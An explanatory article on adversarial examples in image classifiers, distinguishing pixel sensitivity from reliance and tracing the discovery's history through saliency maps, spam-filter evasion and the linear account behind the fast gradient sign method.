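# Adversarial examples and the sensitivity of image classifiers to individual pixels

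## What pixel sensitivity, input reliance and adversarial examples are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "panda" or "car wheel". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The alteration can be so small that the two pictures look identical to a person, yet the network labels only the original correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a panda to explain this.

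According to one common account, researchers studying how much each pixel influences a network's answer noticed that tiny, well-aimed changes could flip the answer, which showed that networks depend on details of the input that people overlook. This account makes a historical claim, that studies of pixel influence led to the discovery of adversarial examples, and an explanatory one, that classifiers are brittle because they are sensitive to low-salience features (details that do not stand out). *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) lists a version of the explanatory claim among the hypotheses then under investigation, namely that networks pick up features that predict very well on the training set but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. It adds that the field had no consensus on an explanation.

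But "sensitivity", "low-salience" and "brittle" each have more than one meaning in this literature, and whether the explanatory claim is true can depend on which meaning is used.

### Pixels, scores and gradients

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale picture h pixels high and w pixels wide as a vector of hw values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour picture has 3hw values, one per pixel for each of red, green and blue. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Image files often store each value in 8 bits, so the smallest step they can record is 1/255, or about 0.004.

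The network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, from this vector. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the label is always the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. If a photograph of a dog gets logits of 4.1 for "dog", 3.6 for "wolf" and 0.2 for "cat", the margin is 0.5. Lowering the dog logit or raising the wolf logit changes the label once the margin falls below zero.

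How fast does the margin, or any other output, move when one input value rises a little and everything else stays fixed? That rate is a partial derivative, and the list of all of them is the input gradient, with one number per pixel and colour channel. For a small change δ to the picture, the output changes by roughly

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where the g's are the entries of the gradient. If a pixel's entry is 0.5 and its value rises by 0.01, the output rises by about 0.005. This is a straight-line approximation to a curved function, and it can fail badly away from the picture where somebody computed it.

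Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the input gradient into a picture of its own. They started from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given picture the gradient entries act like the weights of a linear model. So they computed the gradient of a class score, took the largest absolute entry across the three colour channels for each pixel, and displayed the result. This is the simplest kind of saliency map, and it needs only one backward pass through the network. (Vision scientists also use the term for a map of where people's eyes go, which is a different thing.)

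Simonyan and his co-authors describe the large entries as marking the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". That description could be read as instructions for an attack, which may be why the historical claim sounds plausible.

### How small is small, and how many pixels

"Slightly" needs a number, and the perturbation budget supplies it. An L-infinity budget limits the largest change to any single value. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the change: square every individual change, add the squares, take the root. An L0 budget limits how many pixels may change, with no limit on how far each one moves. (For colour pictures Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs.)

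Whether a change counts as small depends heavily on which budget is used. Turning one black pixel white in a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a change of size 1 by all of these measures. Moving every pixel by the minimum step of 1/255 instead gives an L0 size of 50,176, an L-infinity size of 0.004 and an L2 size of 0.88. The L2 size is almost the same for both changes, yet a person may spot the white dot and would be very unlikely to notice the other change. Carlini and Wagner treat these measures as reasonable approximations of how different two pictures look, but say that none of them is perfect.

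People who call a network "sensitive to individual pixels" may mean that a large change to one pixel changes the output a lot. They may also mean that each of many thousands of pixels has a tiny effect, and that these effects add up when someone chooses the direction of every change so that they do. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes this second mechanism. Carlini and Wagner report an extreme case in which they made Inception v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

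In such a case, the phrase "individual pixels" is misleading. If the effect is spread evenly over 50,000 pixels, restoring any one of them undoes one fifty-thousandth of it. A successful attack on a single pixel and a successful attack on all pixels at once therefore support different claims about the network, and evidence for one claim does not establish the other.

### What counts as brittle

For a fixed budget, a classifier's brittleness is the share of pictures it gets wrong when an opponent can make the most damaging change within the budget to each picture. A picture x with correct label y counts as safe only if the classifier returns y on x + δ for every change δ within the budget.

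Common corruptions, such as snow on the lens, differ from adversarial perturbations because nobody tailors them to the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over disturbances that occur in practice, and adversarial robustness as worst-case accuracy under small changes tailored to the classifier. Its test set covers 15 corruptions, including fog, frost, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each.

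Robustness to adversarial changes and robustness to common corruptions are loosely related at best, so improving one may or may not improve the other. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) gives evidence that more adversarial robustness does not imply more robustness to common corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against adversarial examples made predictions much steadier under common disturbances, even though attackers had already bypassed it. "Brittle" here always refers to errors under small, chosen changes, not errors caused by weather, blur or an unfamiliar camera.

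### Sensitivity and reliance

Sensitivity is how much a classifier's output changes when an input value changes. The input gradient measures it for very small changes around a given input. Reliance is how much the classifier's correct predictions depend on the information in a feature of the input, such as a pixel, a patch, or a more diffuse property like colour or texture. Experimenters measure reliance by removing or replacing that information and checking how the predictions change.

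Zeiler and Fergus ran an early experiment in removing parts of an image in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They slid a small grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the score of the correct class fell at each position. Bau (2024) reports in *Salience Maps* that covering most parts of a picture had very little effect, while covering a few places, such as the face of a Pomeranian, had a very large one. Zeiler and Fergus called this a "sensitivity analysis", but in the terms used here it is much closer to a test of reliance, since a grey square over a dog's face is a large change that destroys information.

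A measurement of reliance always depends on how the experimenter removes information from the image and what replaces it. Bau asks why the cover should be a grey square and not, say, a blur. The same problem arises with larger features such as shape and texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disrupted local shape by shuffling patches of each picture, and suppressed texture with a smoothing filter. Relative accuracy (accuracy after the treatment divided by accuracy before it) averaged 0.24 across classes with shape disrupted and 0.62 with texture suppressed, which suggests heavier reliance on shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) objects that such treatments are not directly comparable, because shuffling may remove more of the information that separates categories than smoothing does.

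Sensitivity and reliance can come apart completely, and two small calculations are enough to show it.

The first comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their network has a single input x and computes

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output equals x between 0 and 1, then saturates, staying at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the slope is therefore zero, so a gradient-based saliency map gives this input no importance. But changing x from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the network's entire output depends on this input, even though small changes around x = 2 have no effect.

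Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the path from a neutral baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the distance. Here the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full output.

Saturation also occurs in real image networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the pixel values of 30 randomly chosen photographs up from zero towards the originals and measured how an Inception network's activity changed. Once the scaling factor passed 0.6, the pattern of activity in the deepest Inception layer barely changed direction (its cosine distance from the final pattern was below 0.01), although the pictures still became a good deal brighter.

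In the other calculation, a classifier is sensitive to pixels it does not rely on. Its training set has 100 pixels that are black in every picture, as the corners of scanned handwritten digits tend to be, and its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its pixel. A black pixel has value 0, so the weights of these 100 pixels keep their random starting values. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) uses this mechanism to prove results about small neural networks.

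Say the 100 leftover weights have size 0.05, some positive and some negative. Raise each pixel by 0.2 where its weight is positive and lower it by 0.2 where the weight is negative. Each pixel adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the score, and together they shift it by 1.0. Any picture whose score lay less than 1.0 above the decision threshold can now change class if the attacker flips all the signs. (The sum ignores the pixel range. Real black pixels cannot get darker, so only about half of them would help and the shift would be nearer 0.5.)

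The classifier does not rely on these pixels at all. They are already black in every ordinary picture, so replacing them with black changes nothing.

This particular weakness is also easy to remove with weight decay, or L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. A weight that receives no other updates ends up at (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times its starting value after T steps, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. With ηλ = 0.0001 and 50,000 steps, less than one per cent of the weight remains, and the shift of 1.0 shrinks to about 0.007. Shrinking those 100 weights would not change accuracy on ordinary pictures.

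Researchers who study saliency maps make the same distinction under other names. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) separates local attribution, which describes the response to infinitesimally small changes, from global attribution, which describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can satisfy even weak versions of both the local and global requirements. A bright pixel on a gradient map is therefore evidence of sensitivity, but finding out whether the network relies on that pixel requires removing its information and checking how the output changes.

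### What "low salience" can mean

A feature may be low-salience to people, meaning they find it hard to see, or low-salience on a saliency map, meaning the map gives it a low score. It may also be a weak predictor, meaning that knowing it alone barely helps to predict the label. A feature can have one of these properties without the others. The always-black pixels predict nothing, yet a gradient map scores them as highly as any other pixel with a weight of 0.05. The saturated input scores zero but could be the best predictor in the picture. A pattern of single 1/255 steps is practically invisible to people, whether or not it helps predict the label.

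The claim that low-salience features explain adversarial examples depends on what "low-salience" means. If it means hard for people to see, the claim is a substantive hypothesis that networks use patterns that carry real information about the label but that people miss. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* makes this version of the claim about features that strongly predict the label, so anyone who takes "low-salience" to mean weakly predictive will read it as saying the opposite.

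If the claim is about gradient maps, it is nearly self-contradictory. A gradient map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, so a low score means by definition that the output hardly responds to changes in that pixel. The claim can hold only if very many low scores add up to a large effect.

If it is about weak predictors, there are again two possibilities. A network could combine thousands of weak cues into a reliable classification, in which case it relies on them jointly and an attacker can manipulate them together. Or the network could be sensitive to inputs that predict nothing, like the black corners. It would then be brittle without depending on any overlooked detail, and the common account would be right that the network is sensitive to these inputs but wrong that it relies on them.

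## What the historical record shows about the origin of adversarial examples

According to the historical half of the common account, studies of pixel influence led to the discovery of adversarial examples. If so, documents should show that those studies came first, and that the people who found adversarial examples cited them or remembered starting from them. Some of this is true, but the best-known study of pixel influence, by Simonyan and colleagues, came too late to have led to the discovery.

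### Gradients as explanations

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) wanted to know why a model gave a particular answer for a particular input. Most methods then in use ranked features by their usefulness across a whole data set, which can hide what matters in a single case. Baehrens and colleagues instead took the gradient, at the given input, of the probability that the label differs from the one the model chose. They called the result an explanation vector. If an entry is large and positive, raising that feature makes the chosen label less likely.

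Their main application was drug discovery. They trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA. They then computed explanation vectors for another 4,512 compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists knew to be toxic had positive gradients. The vectors also reproduced a known exception, which is that epoxides generally make a molecule mutagenic but don't do so in steroids.

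A smaller demonstration in the same paper closely resembles an attack. Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine (a standard classifier of the time) on 100 scans of handwritten twos and eights, each 16 by 16 pixels. They computed the explanation vector for a given digit and changed the digit in equal steps along it, towards the other class. Some of the twos became eights, and they concluded that the vectors show "how to edit our example digits to change the assigned class label". They also wrote down the optimisation problem that an explanation vector solves, which is the same one an attacker faces under a limit on the L2 norm of the change: among all changes of a fixed length, find the one that most raises the probability of a different label.

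The researchers missed adversarial examples because their edits were visible. To turn a two into an eight, the vector added the strokes that the two lacked, and they naturally took this as a sign that the explanation made sense.

But their method more or less guarantees strokes. A support vector machine does not output probabilities, so they fitted a smooth imitation of it, a Parzen window classifier, which compares a new image with every training image and gives the nearer ones more weight. Their formula for the imitation's gradient simplifies to

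p(1 − p)/σ² × (m₁ − m₀),

where p is the probability of the other class, σ is the width of the comparison window, m₁ is a weighted average of the training images in the other class, and m₀ is the same kind of average for the digit's own class. For a two, the direction is therefore an average eight minus an average two, and that difference has to look like pen strokes. Nothing forces the gradient of a deep network to look like that.

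The paper also notes that an explanation vector can be zero in the middle of a cluster of examples even when one feature decides the class. As in the saturated network described earlier, the classifier relies on a feature without being sensitive to small changes in it. For such cases the paper proposes looking at second derivatives, which identify the relevant feature but not whether to raise or lower it.

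Simonyan and colleagues applied input gradients to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs, and they credit Baehrens and colleagues with an earlier use of a similar technique. To find objects with their saliency maps, they took the most influential 5 per cent of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least influential 30 per cent as samples of the background's. A segmentation algorithm then used these samples to divide the rest of the picture. The method had an error of 46.4 per cent in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, without boxes marking the objects.

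The procedure works only if the influential pixels lie on the object, and Simonyan and colleagues expected them to. So the first well-known saliency maps for large image networks suggested that the networks relied on sensible parts of the image. In the common account, studies of this kind showed nearly the opposite.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to an attack. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise the score of a chosen class, while penalising large pixel values. The resulting images showed several aspects of the class at once. The same method would become an attack if it started from a photograph of something else and penalised large changes to the pixels instead of large pixel values.

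### What Szegedy and colleagues did

Szegedy and colleagues did almost exactly that in a paper published the same month, December 2013. The first half of the paper is about whether single units deep inside a network stand for recognisable things, not about attacks. They found that random combinations of units were just as easy to interpret as the units themselves.

They then turned from inspecting units to inspecting the network's whole mapping from input to output, citing Baehrens and colleagues as an example of explaining a model's decisions. They mention that such analyses can locate an object using a model trained only on labels, but they do not cite Simonyan and colleagues, who were doing this. They also do not cite any paper from computer security.

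Their target was an assumption that most people in the field took for granted, namely that a tiny change to a correctly classified picture leaves its label alone. To test it, they took a picture x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f return l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The second condition keeps the result a valid picture. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they replaced the requirement on the label with a penalty and minimised

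c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss is large when the network gives label l a low probability, and c sets the price of changing the picture. They repeated the search with different values of c to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. The search algorithm (L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser) needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at every step. A backward pass through the network supplies it, as it does for a saliency map.

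The search succeeded on every picture they tried, in all the networks they studied. They altered pictures of a school bus and various other things so that AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, labelled them "ostrich". The distortion, meaning the square root of the mean squared change per pixel value, averaged 0.0065 over 64 pictures. That is less than two steps on the usual 8-bit scale, or an L2 length of about 2.5 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

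Communications of the ACM notes in its account of the school bus that these changes extended across the whole image. The original result for image networks therefore didn't show that changing one pixel would be enough to change the classification.

A comparison with random noise used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51 per cent. Changes chosen to cause errors, with a distortion of about 0.06, reduced it to 0 per cent. The noise was roughly 17 times as large as these changes but caused about half the loss in accuracy, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

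The digit experiments also produced a result that is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on depth. A linear classifier misread every digit at an average distortion of 0.062, and a network with two hidden layers of 100 units did so at 0.058, although its test error on ordinary digits was much lower (1.6 per cent against 7.4). Strong weight decay raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14, but it then misread about a fifth of ordinary digits.

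Szegedy and colleagues then fed the altered digits to other models. Changes made for a network with layers of 200 units caused errors on 20.3 per cent of digits in a network with layers of 100, while changes made for the smaller network caused 6.6 per cent errors in the larger one. They also split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each, so the two networks shared no training pictures. Transfer between them was modest. Changes made for the first caused 5.9 per cent errors in the second, against 2.4 per cent for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged these changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43 per cent, while noise of that size caused only 2.7 per cent.

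This is the paper's most informative experiment on the question of reliance. If all of a network's weak points came from leftovers of its random starting weights, like the always-black corners described earlier, a network with a different random start should not share them, and enlarging the changes should help about as little as enlarging noise does. The 43 per cent is evidence that the two networks learned something in common from different samples of digits, but we can't tell from it whether what they learned helps to predict the label.

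The analysis in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" covers only sensitivity. The paper gives an upper bound on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can enlarge a change, with factors ranging from 2.75 to 11. Multiplied together, these factors allow a change to grow nearly 800,000-fold by the output. The paper notes that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist. It does not claim to explain why the examples transfer.

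*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, written for a reading group that November, attributed adversarial examples to the gaps between training images. It argued that even ten million images leave most of the space of possible images empty, and that training gives a network no reason to vary smoothly in the gaps, so "the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do". This explanation doesn't require the network to depend on details that people overlook.

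### How the discoverers remember it

In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy recalls that he found adversarial examples in 2011, before the paper on them was published, and set them aside. He and his manager had planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he was "too lazy" to write it. Wojciech Zaremba later proposed a joint paper on various odd properties of neural networks. Other contributors dropped out, and most of what remained was about adversarial examples. The published paper partly supports this account, because its section on adversarial examples is titled "Blind Spots in Neural Networks".

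Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* gives a different reason for the delay, which is that the Google team waited two years to be sure the effect was real. It dates the paper to 2014, which would put the discovery in about 2012. Both accounts are recollections from years afterwards, and the exact year of the discovery is uncertain, but in either account Szegedy had his result well before anyone published a saliency map for a large image network.

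The interview does not cover what Szegedy was doing when he found adversarial examples. The fullest account comes from a co-author, Ian Goodfellow, through second-hand notes on his guest lecture for a Stanford computer vision course. *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020), which contains these notes, records that Szegedy wanted to understand how his network worked. He took a picture of one object and used gradient ascent to change it until the network recognised it as another. To his surprise, the finished picture looked hardly different from the original. The slides of an earlier lecture at Berkeley, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016), include one titled "Turning Objects into 'Airplanes'", which fits this account.

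If the notes are accurate, Szegedy was repeating, probably unintentionally and on a much larger model, the experiment that Baehrens and colleagues had done with twos and eights. Their digit gained the missing strokes as they moved it towards another class, but nothing new seemed to appear in Szegedy's photograph when he did the same.

This is the best evidence for the common account, but it is one co-author's version of events, written down by a third party. The story may well have become tidier over years of lecturing.

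### Spam filters and the older line of work

People had been fooling classifiers on purpose for about a decade by then. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks on spam filters. Lowd and Meek followed in 2005. Both groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. Spammers were doing this in practice by misspelling words that filters associate with spam and adding words common in legitimate mail.

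A linear spam filter adds up a weight for each word in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a message scores 2.5 and the threshold is 2. Adding three innocent words with a weight of −0.3 each lowers the score to 1.6, and the message gets through. The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, so a spammer who picks the words with the most negative weights is following the gradient.

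In a 2013 paper on evading classifiers at test time, Biggio and colleagues explicitly followed the gradient of the classifier's output to find changes to the input. Goodfellow summarizes the paper as "fool neural nets" in his Berkeley slides and places it before Szegedy's on a timeline that begins with Dalvi.

Biggio has a stake in this history, since his own work is part of what he wants people to remember, but others give a similar account. Doug Tygar, a Berkeley professor who had studied such attacks for ten years, told Popular Science that the technique had moved from simpler machine learning to deep networks. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also points back to the spam papers. *Back in Black* (2021) dates the first paper to 2013 if the field covers only convolutional networks, and considerably earlier if it includes spam filters. It is still common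 to start with Szegedy, as *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) does.

Szegedy and colleagues did go beyond the spam papers by making changes that nobody could see, as in the picture of the school bus. A reader can see the extra words in a doctored email, and that attack succeeds as long as the message still makes sense. The timing also helped the work attract interest. Goodfellow (2018) observes that until about 2013 most researchers were not interested in adversarial examples, because classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that one more was no surprise.

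### Common ancestors and a common tool

Simonyan's saliency maps cannot have led to the discovery. The two papers appeared in the same month, neither cites the other, and Szegedy had found his result at least a year earlier. The work of Baehrens and colleagues is a better candidate because it is older and Szegedy's paper cites it at the relevant point. But the 2013 citation shows only that the authors knew the work when they wrote up the result, not that Szegedy had it in mind in 2011, and none of the recollections mention it.

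The researchers were more closely connected than their citations show. Simonyan and colleagues took their method of generating images from a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and others, who had used gradient ascent on the pixels to find the input that most strongly activates a given unit. Erhan also co-authored Szegedy's paper, as did Rob Fergus, who in the same year had slid grey squares across photographs with Matthew Zeiler. Adversarial examples entered the literature on image networks through people who were trying to see what networks had learned, and the common account would be fair if it claimed only that.

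These groups all used the input gradient. Anyone who trains a neural network can already compute it, because training uses the same backward pass to adjust the weights. Baehrens used the gradient to explain a decision, Simonyan to find an object, and Biggio to get past a detector. Several groups could have put it to different uses within a few years without learning the technique from one another.

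The common account also omits the security research. Those attacks grew out of a practical contest with spammers and owed nothing to studies of pixels. An attack built directly on a saliency map came later, about two years after both December 2013 papers, when Papernot and colleagues used one to choose which few pixels to change.

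## Calculations of how many small pixel effects add up

Szegedy and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier also misread altered digits, which did not fit the early guess that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks caused such errors. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that what makes linear classifiers vulnerable also makes deep networks vulnerable. Their argument uses little more than addition, and it can be used to calculate how much of an attack's effect comes from any one pixel.

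### The linear account

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker adds a change η to the picture, the score changes by

w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

Suppose an attacker can change each input value by at most ε. The attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. This raises the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs. A larger picture has more inputs but the same limit ε, so changing each value by less than 1/255 can still change the score a lot if n is large enough.

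In a deep network the input gradient takes the place of the weights, and the same sum gives roughly the change in the margin. The attacker wants that sum to be as negative as possible, so each value moves by ε against the sign of its gradient entry. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the recipe in terms of the training loss J, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability:

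η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

With two classes, the loss rises exactly when the margin falls, so both procedures produce the same change. This procedure, called the fast gradient sign method, requires a single backward pass, whereas Szegedy's search required one at every step.

Goodfellow and his co-authors expected the straight-line approximation to hold even for deep networks, where it could easily fail, because engineers build these networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. One common part, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

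"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports tests of the method on MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, which allows each pixel to change by a quarter of the range from black to white. A linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered digits. A maxout network, a deep network made of piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. The changes were visible, at about four times the distortion that Szegedy needed, but people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15 per cent at ε = 0.1. On a photograph, altering pixels by the smallest step in an 8-bit file was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image network.

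The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer. If networks trained for the same task learn nearly the same linear classifier, a change that fools one should fool others, even when they share no training pictures. To test this, the researchers altered digits to fool a maxout network and gave them to two other models. When a linear softmax classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time. When an RBF network, whose units respond only near a stored template, got a digit wrong, it chose the same label 54.3 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that linearity is a major cause of transfer but does not explain all of it.

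### The worst change under each budget

The sum εmn is one case of a general rule. To first order, the largest change an attacker can cause is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove this for the loss in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, and it also holds for the margin. For an L-infinity budget, the dual norm is the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. For an L2 budget, it is the L2 norm, and the best change to the input points along the gradient.

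If the limit is instead on the number of pixels changed, each pixel can contribute at most its gradient entry times the distance it can still move before reaching black or white, summed over the three colour channels. In a linear model these contributions don't affect one another, so the best attack on k pixels changes the k with the largest contributions, and its total effect is their sum.

The label changes when the total exceeds the margin. An attacker with an L-infinity or L2 budget therefore needs a budget of roughly

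margin ÷ dual norm of the gradient.

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, has positive and negative weights that all have size 0.01. A common L-infinity budget lets each input value change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If every value changes by that amount in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of only 0.017. The chosen change therefore shifts the score about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as much as typical noise of the same size.

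This is also why training on images with random noise gives poor protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on images of digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2 per cent of the digits altered by the fast gradient sign method.

A single pixel in this classifier can contribute at most 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, even if all three of its colour values move across their full range. Matching the shift of 0.96 takes about 32 pixels, or 3 per cent of the picture. If the margin is 0.9, no change to any one pixel can alter the label.

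Another classifier could have the same total weight, with all of it on ten pixels. The 30 values in those pixels would each have a weight of 1.024, and the other 3,042 values would have a weight of zero.

| Change to the picture | Shift with weight spread evenly | Shift with weight on ten pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255, signs chosen | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Every value by 8/255, random signs (standard deviation) | 0.017 | 0.18 |
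| L2 length of 1.74, best direction | 0.96 | 9.8 |
| One pixel over its full range | 0.03 | 3.1 |

The L-infinity attack has the same effect on both classifiers because it depends only on the sum of the weights. Its success therefore doesn't show whether the sensitivity is concentrated in a few pixels or spread over the whole picture. An attack that changes only a few pixels can distinguish these cases, which is why "One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" later presented its results as a challenge to the linear account.

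For deep networks, though, the few-pixel calculation is the least reliable of these, because turning a black pixel white is a large change and the gradient describes only the effects of small ones.

### How far the straight line holds

A ReLU network divides the space of pictures into regions, and its output is exactly linear within each region. In its strictest form, the linear explanation of adversarial examples implies that a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different regions. The network was also less linear along the direction of the fast gradient sign method than along random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

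A network's output is not strictly linear along a line that crosses many linear regions. But the slope can change only a little at each border, and an attacker needs the sum of the pixel effects to be only roughly right. To test whether the linear approximation is good enough, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and at many strengths of regularisation, then attacked them with a multi-step method that could move each value by 0.5 per cent of its range. The share of pictures whose label changed followed the average size of the gradient almost perfectly, whichever training method was used. For changes this small, first-order effects seem to account for most of the vulnerability. There is much less reason to trust first-order estimates for larger changes, such as ε = 0.25.

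### Larger pictures

Changing each of n inputs by ε, in the direction that raises the output, shifts a weighted sum by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. This shift grows only as √n if m is proportional to 1/√n. Engineers usually choose random starting weights that scale this way, because otherwise the signal would grow or fade from layer to layer. With such weights, an image with 100 times as many inputs has a shift 10 times as large, compared with 100 times if the weights stayed the same size.

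Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this square-root growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional, almost regardless of their design. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks of very similar structure at each size. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew with the square root of the number of inputs, and the networks became more vulnerable, while their accuracy on unaltered pictures was the same at every size. Training on adversarial examples weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, but accuracy had started to fall by the time the dependence was nearly gone.

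Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already done a similar experiment with the opposite result. They pointed out that the score is also a sum over all the pixels. If the picture gets larger while the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the score grows as fast as the attacker's contribution to it. They trained linear support vector machines to tell threes from sevens, once at 28 by 28 pixels and once on digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both made errors on 2.7 per cent of unaltered digits. Fooling them on 99 per cent of digits took changes with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones, which in both cases is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel.

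A small calculation shows how these results are compatible. If each pixel is replaced by a b by b block of copies, a linear classifier can give every enlarged picture its old score by dividing the pixel's weight by b² and applying the result to each copy. The sum of the absolute weights then stays the same, and so does the damage from an L-infinity attack. But standard random starting weights shrink only by a factor of b, so the sum of their absolute values grows by a factor of b. Ordinary training of a layer with a separate weight for every pixel cannot fully correct this, because the copies always have equal values. Their weights therefore receive identical updates, and the random differences between them remain, much like the weights on the always-black corners. A regularised support vector machine has no such random differences.

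Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version of this for all classifiers. If every possible classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to changes of L2 length ε with some probability, then every classifier for digits enlarged b times in each direction is vulnerable to changes of length bε with the same probability, and the reverse also holds. A length of bε spread over b² times as many pixels is the same change per pixel, so adding redundant pixels need not make a picture easier to attack. In their experiments, ordinary training did produce more vulnerable classifiers on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to the training process. After adversarial training, the tolerated L2 length doubled each time the side of the picture doubled, as the theorem predicts if the classifiers are close to the best possible.

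### Concentration of measure

Another line of theory derives adversarial examples from high dimension without using gradients. On a globe, the northern hemisphere plus a strip extending 0.1 radians south of the equator covers 55 per cent of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a hemisphere plus a strip of the same width covers all but about one part in 70 million. This effect, called concentration of measure, applies to any region that fills at least half of the sphere, whatever its shape, so almost every point outside such a region lies very close to it.

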